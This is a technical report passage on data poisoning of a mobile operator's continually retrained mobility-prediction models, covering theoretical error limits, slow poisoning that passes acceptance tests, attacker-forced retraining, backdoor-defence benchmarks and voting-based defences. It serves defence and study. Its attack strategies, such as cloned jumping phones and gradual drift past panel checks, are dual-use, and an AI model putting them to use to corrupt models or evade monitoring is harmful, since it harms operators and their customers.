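### The worst case for any learner

A robust method cannot remove the problem altogether. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in the early 1990s that if a fraction *h* of the training examples is malicious, no learner can guarantee an error below *h*/(1−*h*), which is the ratio of adversarial records to legitimate ones. The formula for the moving average is the same.

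In a simplified version of the argument, 100 of 1,000 records are adversarial. Of the 900 legitimate records, 100 come from phones that leave one station and go next to station A. The attacker's 100 records look the same except that they go to station B. The operator sees 100 phones going to A and 100 going to B, and it would see the same data if the customers were going to B and the attacker's records went to A. Whichever station the model predicts, in one of the two cases it is wrong for 100 of the 900 legitimate records, or 11% (0.1/0.9).

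With 39% malicious records, the limit is 0.39/0.61, or about 64%. From 50% upward the learner can guarantee nothing.

The real loss can be far smaller than the limit. To reach the limit, the attacker must produce records that look like the customers' records, and those of the jumping phones in the example do not. An attacker who copied commuters closely would have to give up the high event rate, and with 50 identities the limit would fall to about 0.5%. The attacker must also match the customers' numbers in every situation it contests, which takes detailed knowledge of their journeys.

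The operator may also have information from outside the training set. In the example, ten trusted customers leaving that station would answer the question. Kearns and Li's result assumes that the learner has no such source.

No learner can guarantee a loss below this limit, and a badly chosen algorithm can lose much more.

### Poisoning systems that update continually

Researchers have recently studied the same question in theory for models that are updated over many rounds. One approach trains each new model on new data while penalising large changes from the previous model. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) shows when this approach can recover from an attacker who knows the model and the data.

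| Poisoned rounds | Type of poison | Can the model be sure to recover? |
|---|---|---|
| A constant share of all rounds | shifts the pattern in the data | no |
| A constant share of all rounds | random noise of unlimited size | no |
| A constant share of all rounds | random noise of limited size | yes |
| A fixed number, however long training lasts | any | yes, with a check on each update |

The first row is closest to the mobility case. An attacker who leaves the phones running poisons every round, and the false journeys shift the pattern. Hu and Duan explain that this shift becomes statistically indistinguishable from a legitimate change, so a penalty strong enough to block the attack would also block real learning. Their proof shows that some problems have no guaranteed solution, but not whether mobility prediction is one of them. It also assumes that the defender sees only the current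 round's data, while an operator can keep older records and a group of trusted devices.

When attacks are rare, it is hard to tell which round was poisoned. A large change in the model may mean that the newest data is poisoned, or that clean data is correcting damage from an earlier round. Hu and Duan's check combines the last two updates to cancel the influence of everything before them. If the result is too large, the system rejects the new round and leaves the model unchanged.

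Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, considered an attacker who watches the model after every update and chooses the next poisoned record based on what they see. They derived an upper limit on the damage any such strategy can do, and used it to choose settings that balance accuracy on clean data against the worst case. The limit applies to estimating an average and to simple linear classifiers, but not to forests of decision trees. It also holds only if there is a restriction on how extreme a poisoned record can be. In the Lund studies, the attacker is assumed to be unable to watch the model in this way.

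*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes continually updated models as more resistant to traditional poisoning and leaves gradual poisoning over several rounds to future research. Kloft and Laskov's update rule suggests why the effect of a single burst of poison fades but that of repeated poisoning may not. Once the attacker stops, clean records move the centre back, and only 37% of the shift remains after *n* of them and 5% after 3*n*. Phones that stay switched on add new poison in every round.

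Attacks may not fade this way in more complex models. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) concerns attackers who poison only one stage of training and have no access to the model. The paper describes a serious shortage of defences and notes that most proposed ones cover only backdoors.

### Frauds that train the next fraud detector

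Banks, for example, retrain their fraud detectors on recent transfers. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) added synthetic frauds to more than a million real transfers from an Italian bank. Their attacker controls victims' accounts, studies the victims' spending, and tests each planned fraud on its own imitation of the bank's detector.

A fraud that got past the bank entered the next training set labelled "legitimate". After the bank retrained, the attacker tried larger sums. The most cautious strategy raised the amount by 75% at a time and the greediest by 175%, within fixed limits. If the bank caught a single fraud, it protected that victim and the attacker had to stop.

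An attacker who knew everything about the detector went unnoticed and stole up to a million euros from 30 victims. When attackers had partial or no knowledge of the detector, the bank detected between 55% and 91% of the attacks. These attacks still lasted up to a couple of months, and the average amount stolen was between €41,995 and €388,342.

Filters that remove outliers did not help much, because the frauds imitated the victims' usual transfers. Paladini and colleagues instead altered legitimate transfers to resemble frauds and added the ones that the current detector missed to the training set, labelled as fraud. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this either stopped the attack completely or cut the stolen sum by 32% to 96%. One type of detector, which relies on active learning, improved less and sometimes got worse. The defence also raised false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending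 on the model.

The fraud attack depends on wrong labels, while a jumping phone's connections are recorded correctly. The closest equivalent in a mobile network is a mistake by the detector that sorts devices into adversarial and legitimate. If it passes an adversarial device and the operator trains the next detector on that device as an example of normal behaviour, the label is wrong in the same way. An operator could copy the defence by simulating jump attacks of many speeds and patterns and adding them to the detector's training data as known attacks. Paladini and colleagues assume that the bank's first training set is clean, because experts have inspected it. An operator cannot inspect 10,000 people's movements that way, but it can check a smaller group.

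### Limits that carry over from one round to the next

Suppose an operator tests each new model on a trusted panel and accepts it if its accuracy is no more than one point below that of the model it replaces. An attacker who lowers accuracy by one point per round can take it from 75% to 65% in ten rounds while every model passes the test. The operator should therefore also keep the first accepted model and run it on the same recent panel events as each new model. If the first model scores two or three points higher, the newer training data has probably done harm.

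The panel needs new members as customers change, and the operator should check each one in person. If the operator relied on the detector alone to approve them, a slow attack could corrupt the panel too.

An operator could cap each device's contribution by training on at most 50 randomly chosen events per identity from a five-day period. The 100 jumping phones would then contribute 2,500 events instead of about 71,000, and their share would fall from 39% to about 2%. The attacker would need about 2,850 phones to get back to 39%. The cap hardly affects the simulated commuters, but it would discard some records of the busier street vendors. An operator with separate models for different groups could set a separate cap for each, but one with a single model would have to accept losing some of the vendors' data.

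**Limiting the change per round.** There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two forests of decision trees, but an operator can count how often the old and new models give different predictions for the panel. It could hold back any new model that changes more than, say, 5% of these predictions until someone has investigated the cause. This forces the attacker to go slowly, but in Nelson's experiments the slow schedules were the ones that kept making progress against ANTIDOTE. The operator therefore also needs to limit the total change since the reference model, because ten permitted steps could add up to a very different model.

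A limit on change also delays good updates. A new railway line might alter 12% of the panel's predictions in a week, and so might the first clean model after a long attack. Hu and Duan describe the same ambiguity. In the second case, automatically blocking the update would keep the poisoned model in service. The operator should instead investigate when an update exceeds the limit, and let a person approve the new model if panel members confirm that they are taking the train.

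## What retraining costs

In the simulated network, computing time is the smallest cost of a retraining round. Wrong predictions for customers and the work of checking each new model both cost far more. These two costs depend on how often the operator retrains, which an attacker can influence.

### Search time

Reselection requires a six-minute search before the attack and another at every retraining. The strategy that Al Atiiq and colleagues recommend requires one 60-minute search and afterwards only refits the chosen algorithm. After *n* retrainings, reselection has taken 6(*n* + 1) minutes of searching, so the two totals are equal after nine retrainings, or about two months if the operator retrains every week.

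This leaves out the refitting itself, and the researchers do not report how long it takes. If one refit takes *f* minutes, the two strategies cost the same after

$$n = \frac{54}{6-f}$$

retrainings. That is 11 retrainings for a one-minute refit and 18 for a three-minute one. If a refit takes six minutes or more, reselection never becomes the more expensive choice.

The searches ran on a server with 48 AMD EPYC 7413 cores and 256 GB of memory. The short search took six minutes, or 4.8 core-hours, and the long one took an hour, or 48 core-hours. At an assumed price of five cents per core-hour, they cost 24 cents and $2.40. A national operator would have far more data, and the researchers warn that other datasets may need a longer search, but even a hundredfold increase in core-hours would bring the cost of the long search to only $240.

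Computing time was more of an obstacle for the researchers. Their experiment needed 300 new searches, which took 30 hours at six minutes each and would have taken 300 hours on the one server at 60 minutes each. They mention limited resources as a reason for leaving longer searches to future work.

### Why minutes matter while the live model is failing

While the operator searches for a replacement model, the rest of the network keeps receiving forecasts from the old one. The simulated commuters produce about 15 events a minute, so if their habits have changed and accuracy has dropped from 75% to 62%, the old model makes about two extra mistakes a minute. That adds up to about 12 extra mistakes during a six-minute search and about 120 during a 60-minute search.

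The extra 54 minutes are worthwhile if the longer search finds a better model. An improvement of one percentage point would avoid 220 mistakes a day, so within about 12 hours it would offset the extra mistakes made during the longer search. That time does not depend on the size of the network, because the mistakes made during the search and the mistakes avoided afterwards both grow with the number of customers. This weakens the case for a short search, at least on clean data. On mixed data, a longer search might simply find an algorithm that fits the attacker's records better.

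In the jump attack, the old model's predictions for customers are as accurate as before, so retraining isn't urgent and customers lose nothing while the operator investigates.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) measured the effect of delay using simulated data streams in which the pattern to be predicted changes partway through. The old model stayed in service during each retraining. When the operator retrained on a fixed schedule, raising the delay from 11 to 520 steps in a 10,000-step stream lowered accuracy by less than one point. The loss was 4.9 points when the pattern switched back and forth every 1,000 steps, because the new model was out of date soon after it arrived.

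### Accuracy on normal data

Training on adversarial records can make a model worse for customers even if every record is true. Most learning algorithms limit the size of the model and use its capacity wherever that removes the most errors, whether customers or adversarial devices caused them.

Suppose a decision tree has room for one more question. A question about the time of day would correct 3,000 errors on commuters' events, and a question about which pair of stations a cloned identity uses would correct 5,000 errors on the attacker's. The algorithm picks the second because it counts all events equally. The four training days contain about 88,600 legitimate events, so accuracy on commuters' events is 3.4 points lower than the same algorithm would have achieved on clean data. A larger model could include both questions. A short search may settle on a small model, which might be one reason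 the long initial search did better, though the Lund researchers did not report model sizes.

Defences can cause a similar loss. *Adversarial training* adds deliberately altered examples to the training set so that the model learns to resist them. In *DODEM*, an early industrial study, Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023) predicted the remaining life of simulated aircraft engines from sensor readings. They altered readings to cause wrong predictions, then retrained seven kinds of neural network on the original data plus altered examples equal to 1% of the training set.

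When every test reading was altered, the retrained networks were up to 67% more robust than ordinary ones, and 40% on average, measured by the size of their prediction errors. They did significantly worse than ordinary networks on unaltered readings. Gungor and colleagues therefore built a system that checks each reading for tampering and uses the retrained network only when it detects some. The system's accuracy then depends on classifying each reading correctly as altered or unaltered.

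Three years later, Nwokoye and colleagues also tried adversarial training on their five tree-based learners, and it was no more dependable. For each training record, they added a copy altered in the same way as the attack they wanted to resist, with either a wrong label or random noise in its features. The table shows accuracy when nobody had poisoned the data, so any loss comes from the defence alone. Where the second column gives two figures, they come from two runs of the same ordinary training.

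| Learner | Ordinary training | With wrong-label copies | With noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94.2% | 5.8% | 68.6% |
| Leveraging bagging | 89.8%, 89.4% | 42.9% | 94.8% |
| Streaming random patches | 93.6%, 94.2% | 11.2% | 92.3% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Adaptive random forest | 94.2% | 12.3% | 94.6% |

The wrong-label version in effect poisons the operator's own data, because it makes half of the training labels false. Streaming random patches scored only 11.2% with this defence on clean data, but 90.6% when the attacker had flipped every label. With two classes, flipping a wrong label makes it right, so the defence probably restored the true labels by accident. An operator would benefit from this only if it knew that nearly all its labels were false.

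The noisy copies lowered accuracy less. Three learners lost between 1.9 and 25.6 points, one gained 5.4, and the adaptive random forest gained 0.4, which is less than the difference between two ordinary runs. The learners that started at exactly 94.2% were probably assigning every record to the same class, so where retraining appears not to reduce accuracy, the original model may have learned very little.

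### Measuring a defence on a model that was never poisoned

In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found the same problem with starting points in a widely used benchmark for defences against backdoors in image classifiers. The benchmark poisons a model, applies a defence and reports the model's loss of accuracy on clean images. Some of that loss would occur in any model put through the same procedure, and its size also depends on how accurate the poisoned model was beforehand, though readers attribute it to removing the backdoor.

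Xu and colleagues propose a control. They train a *twin* with the same recipe, training schedule and random seed, but practically without poison, and apply the identical defence to it. (The benchmark software refuses a poisoning rate of zero, so the twin gets up to ten poisoned images out of 50,000, and they discard it if the attack works on it.) They call the accuracy the twin loses the *tare*, after the weight of an empty container. In their main experiment, the reported cost is then

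$$\text{reported cost} = \text{tare} + \text{what changes because the model was poisoned}$$

Of eight defences tested against one common attack, seven lowered the accuracy of the healthy twin model by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined it. For plain fine-tuning, the reported loss on the poisoned model was 1.01 points and the twin lost 0.13, so only a small part of the loss would have happened without the poisoning. For a defence called SAU, the reported loss was 1.39 points, but the twin lost 2.70. The poisoned model had started about two points below the twin, so the reported figure understated how much accuracy SAU takes from a healthy model.

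The starting model can determine whether fine-tuning produces a gain or a loss. For three of the benchmark's 16 attacks, a configuration error left the poisoned models undertrained, and fine-tuning improved them. Correcting one setting for one of these attacks changed the twins' average result from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78. Two of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full relied on such cases to claim that their defences did not reduce accuracy.

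These numbers come from image models with planted triggers, so they do not carry over to mobility data, but the method does. The Lund researchers could simulate the same 10,000 commuters with the same random seed and no adversarial phones, then refit the model on that data to get the clean comparison that their published curves lack.

Suppose a filter raises legitimate accuracy from 70% to 73% on the attacked network, but lowers it from 75% to 74% on the twin. Reporting only the first pair makes the filter look like a gain of three points. On a network nobody is attacking, it loses one. If the probability of an attack is *p*, the expected cost is

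$$(1-p)\times \text{cost on the twin} + p \times \text{cost on the attacked network}$$

where a gain counts as a negative cost. Here that is (1 − *p*) − 3*p*, so the filter is worth having only if *p* is above 25%.

A live operator cannot simulate its customers exactly, but it can run its filter on records from an earlier month in which it found no sign of attack. If that month did include an attack, the result would be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

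### What a fixed algorithm loses as customers change

Al Atiiq and colleagues concede that a fixed algorithm may lose accuracy as customers' habits change, but they did not measure the loss.

Keeping the same algorithm is much less restrictive than keeping the same fitted model. Dasari compared a frozen copy of a simple linear classifier with one refitted on a schedule. After the pattern changed, the refitted copy scored 65.8% on artificial data against 50.5% for the frozen one, 84.4% against 28.7% on network intrusion records, and 70.4% against 48.9% on loan defaults. The same type of rule produced the labels in the artificial data before and after the change, so the algorithm was bound to remain suitable there. This is not guaranteed for mobility data. A forest tuned for commuters might need different settings once half of them work from home.

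The operator can run a new algorithm search once a quarter and compare the result with the refitted model on trusted devices. If the new algorithm scores two points higher, the operator is losing two points by keeping the old one.

Dasari found that updating the deployed model after every record avoids most retraining decisions. A model updated this way scored 77.4% on the artificial data without ever being fully retrained, and none of the retraining policies did noticeably better. This method is a poor choice for a network under attack, because each false journey would change the live model as soon as the device moved on, and the operator would have no finished training set to filter and no new version to test.

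### When to retrain, and who decides

Operators usually retrain on a schedule or in response to an alarm. Dasari compared a fixed schedule with two alarms, one triggered when recent errors exceed a threshold and one that uses ADWIN, a standard drift detector. Each policy was allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. For models that stay frozen between retrainings, the schedule beat both alarms by about nine points after a sudden change and by 10 to 16 points after a gradual one. The error threshold did slightly better than the schedule only when patterns kept alternating, and that difference could be due to chance.

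The threshold policy used 66% to 77% of its budget before the real change happened. The published settings suggest that chance variation was setting off the alarm, which triggered when the error rate over the last 200 predictions passed 27%. The normal rate was 23.8%, and over 200 predictions chance alone moves it by about three points (one standard deviation), so roughly one window in seven would cross the threshold without any real change. For a mobility operator scoring 22,000 events a day, chance would move the daily error rate by only 0.3 points, but weekends, holidays and attackers could also move it.

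More tests also mean more false alarms, a problem that *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (2026) examines for models under continuous monitoring. If the operator tests each of the mobility model's 20 input columns daily at the usual 5% level and the tests are independent, at least one raises a false alarm on 64% of days. That is about 234 days a year, enough that staff will stop reading the alarms.

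An attacker can set off the same alarms deliberately and cause what Al Atiiq and colleagues call a "never-ending cycle of retraining". This could take few devices. If the operator retrains whenever total accuracy falls by five points, 12 jumping phones are enough, since they lower it from 75.2% to 69.8% when the model gets all their events wrong. Once the retrained model has learned their pattern, the attacker moves the phones to different stations and accuracy falls again.

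An operator that checks accuracy once a day would retrain at most 365 times a year. At six minutes each, those retrainings would use about $88 of computing at the price assumed above. Retraining continuously, at 240 rounds a day, would occupy the whole server all year and cost about $21,000. If a person spent four hours checking each new model, 365 retrainings would require 1,460 hours of work, most of a full-time job. The operator would more likely stop checking and deploy whatever the search produces, and poisoned data does the most harm when models go unchecked.

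*Cost Harvesting*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE, covers attackers who drive up the cost of a victim's AI service. It lists floods of queries, unusually demanding queries and prompts that make AI agents waste resources. It does not list forced retraining, which also drives up the victim's costs.

An attacker can also use up a limited number of retrainings before a genuine change arrives. In Dasari's runs, this happened by chance, without an attacker. With identical settings, all five retrainings occurred before the change in two of three random versions of the data, and after it in the third. Conversely, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, constructed data streams that change without triggering the usual detectors. An operator that relied on such a detector would keep an outdated model.

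Triggers that start retraining sooner are easier to abuse. *Adaptive Retraining of AI/ML Model for Beyond 5G Networks*, by Gudepu, Chintapalli and colleagues, describes a trigger that looks for unfamiliar traffic so that retraining can start before predictions go wrong. It was tested with a model that forecast data rates on an open-source radio network platform, where the traffic changed at 120 milliseconds. The trigger started retraining at 150 milliseconds, and retraining finished at 260. With a threshold on the model's errors instead, retraining started at 285 milliseconds and the new model took over at 405.

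An attacker could set off that trigger with just two unfamiliar readings, one in each of two successive 15-millisecond blocks. In a follow-up paper, *Generative Adversarial Networks-Based AI/ML Model Adaptive Retraining for Beyond 5G Networks*, Gudepu, Chirumamilla and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier method can retrain too often when traffic varies a lot. The replacement compares incoming traffic with synthetic traffic that imitates the training data. It responded within 10 milliseconds of a change, against 40 for the earlier method and 140 for the threshold. Neither study included an attacker.

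**Putting a price on a retraining.** Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the decision as a trade-off between two costs. Let *c* be the cost of one retraining, *e* the cost of one wrong prediction and *N* the number of predictions in each period. The total over several periods with *k* retrainings is

$$C = eN\left(\alpha k + \sum_t \text{error rate}_t\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

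An α of 0.9 means that one retraining costs as much as getting 90% of a period's predictions wrong. On records of Australian electricity prices, the best schedule in hindsight never retrained when α was 0.9 and retrained 5.6 times on average when α was 0.1. ADWIN, a drift detector, retrained about once in both cases because it doesn't take costs into account. Regol and colleagues' method, which forecasts the accuracy of current and future models, came closer to the best schedule, with 0.1 retrainings when α was 0.9 and 2.5 when it was 0.1.

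For a network under attack, the error rate in this formula should be the error rate for trusted devices. Using the total error rate would make retraining look worthwhile when it teaches the model the attacker's pattern.

The operator can limit forced retraining by basing its alarm on accuracy averaged per device, which the 12 jumping phones would move by about 0.05 points. It can also set a minimum interval between retrainings. Dasari's results support this indirectly, because slow retraining improved the threshold policy after a sudden change, from 49.3% to 71.7%, by keeping it from wasting its budget early. The interval must be longer than a retraining takes. When a retraining took 520 steps and was scheduled every 500, every other retraining was skipped.

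An attacker can't trigger retraining that runs on a fixed schedule, but may be able to predict it. If the model trains on only the last four days of each month (the Lund simulation used a four-day training period), the attacker needs to run the phones only on those days. Training on the whole month forces the attacker to run them all month.

### Customers excluded by mistake

When an operator removes suspicious devices before retraining, it also removes some customers, mostly people who move unusually often. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 customers are couriers who change station as often as the simulated street vendors, and that a detector wrongly flags 100 customers, all of them couriers. The training set loses about 5% of its events but a third of its data on couriers. Forecasts for couriers get worse, while the average for all customers barely changes.

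The damage can also sustain itself. If the detector ranks devices by how badly the model predicts them, a courier excluded from one training set gets worse predictions from the next model, looks more abnormal and is more likely to be excluded again. The operator can test for this by counting customers flagged in three successive rounds. If errors were independent and occurred at a 1% rate, the expected count among 10,000 customers would be 0.01. If the operator finds 60, the detector is repeatedly flagging one kind of device, and the operator should check whether those devices belong to attackers or couriers.

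Gungor and colleagues' results suggest that mistakes matter most when attacks are rare, as they normally are on a mobile network. On one of their datasets, the better detector scored 98% when a fifth of the readings were adversarial and 78% when 1% were. The score counts both missed attacks and false alarms, with more weight on missed attacks. Part of the drop occurs because, even at the same false alarm rate, false alarms make up a larger share of flagged readings when attacks are rare, as in the earlier example where half of the flagged devices belonged to customers.

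### One operator over one year

The following comparison uses the simulated network and a set of invented but plausible rates. It counts only predictions for legitimate customers.

- The network has 10,000 commuters and 22,000 events a day, about 8 million a year. A newly trained model on clean data is right 75% of the time.
- Habits change steadily, so each model loses one percentage point for every month since its training.
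- The operator trains on the month just ended, and retrains at the end of every month from January to November.
- An attacker runs 100 jumping phones in May and June. The models trained on those months would serve in June and July.
- Refitting on the mixed data costs customers five points, and a new search on it costs ten.
- The filter, where the operator uses one, wrongly removes 1% of customers, who then lose ten points.
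- The panel test compares each new model with the old one on trusted devices and keeps whichever is better.

The table shows how many extra wrong predictions occur in the year, compared with a model that never ages and never trains on poisoned data. The last column shows the same count for an otherwise identical year without the attacker.

| Policy | With the attack | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 482,000 | 482,000 |
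| New search every month | 174,000 | 40,000 |
| Refit every month | 107,000 | 40,000 |
| Refit every month, with a filter that misses the attack | 115,000 | 48,000 |
| Refit every month, with a panel test | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Refit every month, with a filter that catches the attack | 48,000 | 48,000 |

Never retraining is by far the worst policy here, even in the year of the attack, because steadily losing one point of accuracy a month adds up to a larger loss than two bad months. If habits changed a tenth as fast, never retraining would cause 48,000 extra errors and monthly refitting on all the data about 71,000, so never retraining would be the better of the two.

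The filter that catches everything causes 8,000 extra errors in a quiet year and prevents 59,000 in the year of the attack. On average, it reduces errors if the chance of such an attack is above about 12% a year. The panel test adds no errors for customers in a quiet year. It prevents fewer errors during the attack because the operator has to keep an ageing model until clean data returns, and its main drawback is the work of recruiting and checking the panel.

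The computing costs are nearly the same. Eleven monthly searches plus the initial one take 72 minutes, or $2.88 at the earlier price, against $2.40 for the single long search plus eleven refits of unknown length. People's time matters far more. Assume that checking and deploying each model takes four hours at $100 an hour, so *c* = $400, and that each wrong prediction costs one cent. In a year without an attack, *k* evenly spaced retrainings cost

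$$400k + \frac{4{,}818}{k+1} \text{ dollars}$$

where $4,818 is the cost of the errors if the operator never retrains. Eleven retrainings come to $4,801, almost exactly the same as none. The cheapest choice is two or three a year, at about $2,400. With a hundred times as many customers and the same amount of work per model, the best number rises to about 34, or one every ten or eleven days.

If a small operator followed this calculation and retrained at the end of March, June and September, a model trained on an attacker's records in June would stay in use until the end of September. That is three months, compared with two under monthly retraining. With so few models to check each year, the operator can test each one on trusted devices before deploying it.

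## Other ways to limit or undo the damage

An operator that discovers a poisoned model in service can put off retraining by going back to an older version within minutes, or by trying to remove the influence of the bad records from the current one. It can also prepare for an attack by splitting the training data among several models that vote. For the mobility model, going back to an older version is the most useful option, because refitting takes little compute and the jump attack defeats the usual way of splitting the data.

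### Training several models that vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that does not need to identify any bad records. It works as follows:

1. Choose a number of parts, for example 15.
2. Calculate a hash of each record, a number that depends only on the record's contents and spreads records fairly evenly. The remainder after dividing the hash by 15 decides which part the record joins.
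3. Train a separate model on each part.
4. For each prediction, collect the answers of all 15 models and use the most common one.

An extra record joins one part and can affect only the model trained on that part. This would not hold if the operator assigned records to parts in order of arrival, because one extra record would move every later record to a different part and change nearly every model. Training must also be repeatable, or the other 14 models could change by chance. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the records in each part and fix the random seed.

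Suppose 10 models predict that a phone will go to station A and 5 predict station B. In the worst case, each bad record turns one A vote into a B vote. One bad record makes the vote 9 to 6, two make it 8 to 7, and three make it 7 to 8. The prediction therefore withstands any two added records, whatever they contain. In general, the number of changes it withstands is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

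where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Removing a record counts the same as adding one. Altering a record counts as two changes, because the altered record may move to another part.

A random forest also combines the votes of its trees, but without this guarantee. Each tree normally trains on a random sample that contains about 63% of the records, so one bad record can reach most of the trees.

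Accuracy falls because each model learns from less data. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results on three sets of images. The last column gives the number of training images that could be added or removed with at least half of the test predictions still correct.

| Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one part's model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
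| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

Splitting the data into more parts helps only while each model still has enough data to learn from. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) suggests estimating the largest workable number of parts by dividing the number of records in the dataset by the number the task requires. If a usable mobility model needed 10,000 events, the simulated commuters' 88,600 training events would support about eight parts.

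Computing time is less of a problem. Wang and Feizi trained 16 smaller networks in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network on all the data. Making predictions for 50,000 images took 119 seconds with the vote and 15 seconds without it, but an operator with 22,000 events a day would hardly notice the difference.

### A cloned identity reaches every part

The guarantee is stated in records, and a jumping phone can easily produce many of them. In the simulation by Al Atiiq and colleagues, one cloned identity produced about 1,400 events. A hash over records would scatter these across all 15 parts, about 95 in each, so this one identity could influence every vote. A guarantee that covers two records would not protect against it.

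With 100 jumping phones, each part would receive about 7,400 legitimate events and 4,750 adversarial ones. That is 39% adversarial, the same share as in the undivided data. Each of the operator's 15 models would be as badly poisoned as a single model trained on all the data, and would have only a fifteenth of the data.

The obvious remedy is to hash the subscriber identity instead of the record, so that all of a device's events go to the same part. Cloning then doesn't help the attacker, because phones that share an identity also share a part. A 10-to-5 vote would withstand two adversarial identities, no matter how many events each produced.

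Nobody has tested this on a mobility model, but *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested the same idea in federated learning, where each device trains on its own data. They point out that guarantees based on records fail there, because one malicious device can poison any number of its own records. They therefore hashed each device's user ID to assign it to a group, trained one model per group and took a vote among the models. The system assigns the ID at registration, so an attacker cannot change groups afterwards.

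In one experiment, 1,000 devices holding images of handwritten digits were divided into 500 groups. With 100 malicious devices, the method guaranteed 81% accuracy against any attack. The guaranteed accuracy of an ordinary shared model fell to zero with one malicious device. As with dividing records, using more groups lowered accuracy when there was no attack.

The mobility case is harder, although the following argument is inferred rather than measured. With 15 parts, the defense can never withstand more than seven adversarial identities, even if all the models agree, and the published attack used 50. If those 50 were spread at random, they would reach 14 or 15 of the parts.

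To withstand 50 identities, the operator would need a lead of about 100 votes, for example 301 to 199 among 500 models. Each model would train on data from 20 commuters. Only one would train on a given customer's own journeys, and the others would have to predict them from other people's journeys. Digit recognition does not have this problem, because different people write the same digit in similar ways.

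A national operator with ten million customers could put 20,000 in each part, but the guarantee would still cover only about 50 identities. Fifty jumping identities would produce less than 0.1% of all events there. The method would be most useful against a few devices that target the forecasts for particular stations.

The data can also be split by time. Wang and Feizi mention Temporal Aggregation, which trains each model on data from a different period and has the models vote. It protects against attacks that start too late or end too soon to poison enough models to change the result. If an operator kept 12 models, each trained on a different week, and they voted 10 to 2, the prediction would withstand any three poisoned weeks. This suits short attacks on customers whose habits change slowly. Adversarial phones that stay on for months would poison most of the models.

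### Evidence from a mobile network group and from tables of data

*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, University of Málaga, 2026) measures how much protection the record-splitting method gives and how much energy it uses. The paper is about models that control the radio part of a mobile network, but the test used CIFAR-10 photographs instead of network data. The researchers poisoned between 5% and 40% of the training images to make the model misclassify particular images. They split the training data into 15 parts because more parts lowered accuracy too much.

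| Poisoned share of training images | Accuracy of the vote | Targeted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | around 80% | below 1% |
| 40% | around 80% | 28% |

Targeted errors are the share of targeted images that a clean model classified correctly and the poisoned model got wrong. They began to rise noticeably at 20% poisoning, while accuracy barely changed. An operator that watched only accuracy would have missed the attack.

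The guarantee cannot explain the good results at low poisoning rates. With 15 parts it covers at most seven changed records, while poisoning 5% of the training set changes 2,500 images. More likely, each model saw too few poisoned images to learn the attacker's pattern. A mobility model might not benefit in this way, because each part would contain thousands of jumping events.

Energy use showed no clear link to the share of poisoned images, as Losada and colleagues expected, because training processes a poisoned image like any other. Training with 500 parts, however, used over 200 watt-hours more than training with 15, an increase of more than 10%. At an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, 200 watt-hours costs four cents. The bigger loss was in accuracy, which fell to about 50% with 500 parts. Losada and colleagues compared only these two settings, so they did not measure how much more energy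 the defence uses than an ordinary model.

They also warn that a vote may be too slow for network functions with strict time limits. The delay should matter less for a mobility forecast, which the network can request minutes in advance.

Mobility records are tabular, so experiments on tables are more relevant than experiments on images. In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025) flipped the labels of 2% to 11% of the training records in two small datasets and measured recall, the share of cases in the target class that the model finds. On a table of emails, an ordinary model averaged 0.804. Splitting the records by hash among 3 to 33 models added only 0.014, so it was a poor substitute for removing the poisoned records and training one model, which raised recall to 0.874.

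They also tried sending all the suspicious records to a single model, so that the poison could affect only one vote. When they knew exactly which records were bad, recall was 0.845, against 0.816 when they spread the bad records evenly. On the other dataset, with only 1,525 training records about molecules, both versions did worse than the single poisoned model, 0.722 against 0.793. On the emails, flagging a record after any one warning sign and sending all flagged records to one model reduced recall by 0.47, probably because too few records were left for the other models.

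A mobile operator could use such a *quarantine model* for devices that its detector suspects but cannot confirm as adversarial. For example, the suspected devices might belong to passengers on a new railway. Their model would have only one of 15 votes, so they would benefit little at first. But the operator could test that model separately on trusted customers who take the train. If it predicted their journeys better than the other 14 models did, the suspected devices would probably be genuine, and the operator could return their records to the main training set.

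### Going back to an earlier model

Rollback means putting an earlier model back into service. It needs no training, so it gives the operator time to identify the adversarial devices and retrain without them. It works only if the earlier model predates the attack, and the operator may not know at first whether it does.

Suppose an operator retrains at the end of each month and discovers on 20 July an attack that started on 10 May. The May and June models are poisoned, so the operator has to go back to April's. If models lose one point of accuracy a month and poisoned training lowers accuracy by five points, as in the earlier one-year comparison, April's model is 2.7 points below a model newly trained on clean data, and June's is 5.7 below. Going back therefore raises accuracy for customers by three points, or about 660 fewer wrong predictions a day. An operator that kept only the last two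 versions would no longer have April's model.

To roll back and then retrain, an operator needs to have stored:

- every model it put into service, with the dates of the training data;
- the algorithm, its settings and the random seed, so that it can repeat the training;
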